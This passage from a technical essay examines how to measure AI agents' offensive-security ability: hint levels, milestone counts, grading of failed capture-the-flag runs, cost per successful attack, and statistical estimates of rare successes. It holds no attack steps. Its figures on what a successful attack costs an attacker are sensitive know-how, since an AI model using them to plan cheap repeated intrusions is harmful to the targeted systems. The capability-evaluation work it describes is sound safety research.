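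To test the assumption, an evaluator can fit a second model in which each agent has its own sensitivity to help, and check which model better predicts runs that were not used to fit either one. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for coding agents. One version treated an agent's ability as the sum of its language model's ability and that of the software around it. The other also gave each language model its own sensitivity to the software. Both versions' predictions scored 0.939, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

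This mildly supports adding the effects. But a formula that used only the larger of the two abilities scored 0.937, so the comparison hardly distinguishes between very different formulas. Comparing each agent's predicted and actual solve rates at every level of help would be more informative. Ge and colleagues also warn that their additive model may stop working as developers train models together with specialised software.

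AgentCyberRange's results allow a rough check of whether help affects all agents equally. On its network track, moving from no help to level 2 raised the log-odds by about 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi-2.6, but by only 0.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1. The difference could be chance, but it gives no reason to assume equal effects.

Better data exists on people. *Measurement of Ability in Adaptive Learning and Assessment Systems* (Bolsinova, Deonovic and colleagues, 2022) analysed 3,845 Duolingo users who translated sentences and could look up words as hints. In a model with separate abilities for answering with and without hints, the two correlated at 0.69, so someone who does well with hints doesn't necessarily do well alone. However, the model that best predicted new data used a single ability, with full credit for correct answers without hints, partial credit for correct answers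 with hints, and none for wrong answers. It also needed a separate measure of each person's tendency to use hints, which was almost unrelated to ability. The users chose when to take hints and were learning as they went, so a test with fixed levels of help could give a different result.

### Milestones and grades for failed runs

Counting milestones gives a graded score without giving the agent any help. In the original five-step task, the four agents complete an average of 1.0, 1.9, 2.7 and 3.7 steps before the first failure. If the nearly impossible step comes last, the averages are 0.9, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.1, so milestones separate agents that all need five ordered hints. If it comes first, all four agents average practically zero, and only hints can separate them. An evaluator who doesn't know where the nearly impossible step falls should record both milestones and hints.

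Testing each stage separately also avoids the problem. PentestEval, a benchmark included in He and colleagues' survey, has 346 tasks that each cover one stage of a penetration test. The average score was 0.41, and decision-making was the weakest stage. Testing by stage can reveal a weakness that recurs across many targets, which a hint count for a single target would not show.

A grader can also judge how well an agent worked in a run that failed. Shao and colleagues used CTFJudge to compare agents' work with expert write-ups and grade it on six factors: understanding of the vulnerability, thoroughness of reconnaissance, method of exploitation, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The CTF Competency Index is the average of the six grades.

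Failed runs got much lower grades than successful ones for exploitation, efficiency and adaptability, but similar grades for reconnaissance and understanding the vulnerability. This suggests that the agents often understood the vulnerability but failed to exploit it. A hint count doesn't record how an agent works between hints, so it wouldn't show differences in efficiency or adaptability. The low efficiency grades may partly result from failure, though, because an agent that doesn't find the flag tends to use up its budget.

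Averaging also hides bottlenecks. An agent that scores 100% on five factors and zero on exploitation would get an index of 83%, although it might never solve a task. An agent that scores 83% on all six factors would get the same index and might solve many. An evaluator could tell them apart by supplying a working exploit, which should help the first agent far more.

### What does a success cost?

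An agent can need several hints to succeed reliably and still be cheap to use in an attack. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* illustrates this with expected cost per success (total cost divided by successes). A model solved a cryptography challenge in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so the expected cost per success was $224. The same model solved a network challenge more often, in 4.16% of runs, but each run cost $40.18, so the expected cost per success was $965, about four times as much.

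These figures matter more than the help needed to reach a 50% solve rate if an attacker can retry freely. They matter less if a failed attempt alerts the defenders. The cost also depends on when the evaluator stops a run. Successful runs of the network challenge cost only $7.15 on average because the agent stopped when it reached the goal, while failed runs could continue for up to 1,000 rounds.

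Cost per success has no definite value if the agent never succeeds. After 30 failures at $3.81 each, the evaluator has spent $114 and can conclude only that a success costs at least $40, with 95% confidence. The amount of help needed can still distinguish between such agents. Irregular recommends reporting how much the evaluator spent before giving up, including the cost of any human help, since a task unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

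The cost per success can also stay about the same while ability improves. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, including one that GPT-5.5 had never solved. The model's average cost per success across Irregular's challenges was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. The four scenarios it never solved have no cost per success, so the cost figures don't show which one it came closest to solving.

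### Estimating successes too rare to see

An agent's results on other tasks provide some information about a task it has failed on every run. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume that a model's solve rates across a set of problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to a limited number of attempts, concentrate further attempts on the hardest problems, and then predict pass@k for many more attempts. In their tests, their predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods.

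The same curve gives an estimate for a single task. Suppose it has parameters 0.5 and 4.5, which means an average solve rate of 10%. After 30 failures on one task, the estimated solve rate for that task is 0.5/(0.5 + 4.5 + 30), or 1.4%. Two agents that have each failed a task 30 times can get different estimates, but only because they performed differently on other tasks. The method also assumes that every task has a solve rate above zero, which isn't true of all hacking tasks.

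Importance sampling estimates how often a rare event happens by using an altered process that makes the event more common, then correcting for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to rare harmful outputs. In principle, the altered process could be the agent with a hint. The evaluator would calculate how probable the same outputs would have been without the hint, and use this to estimate the unaided solve rate from the successes with help. This would work badly if the hint steered the agent away from a route it would normally take. Yang and colleagues warn that when the altered process rarely produces an important kind of success, the few examples that appear can get enormous weights and ruin the estimate.

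Long runs are an even bigger problem. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a model before and after trial-and-error training. The trained model's individual actions were about as likely under the original model as the original model's own actions, but over a whole successful run, the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities reached about 228. If that is a natural log, the trained model was about 10^99 times as likely to produce the run. A hint could plausibly change an agent's behaviour by a similar amount, and weights that extreme would make the estimate useless.

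Even an accurate estimate of an agent's solve rate wouldn't show why it rarely succeeds. A solve rate of one in a million could come from twenty steps that each succeed half the time, or from a single step that almost always fails. One well-chosen hint would only double the agent's chances in the first case, but would make it succeed nearly every time in the second.
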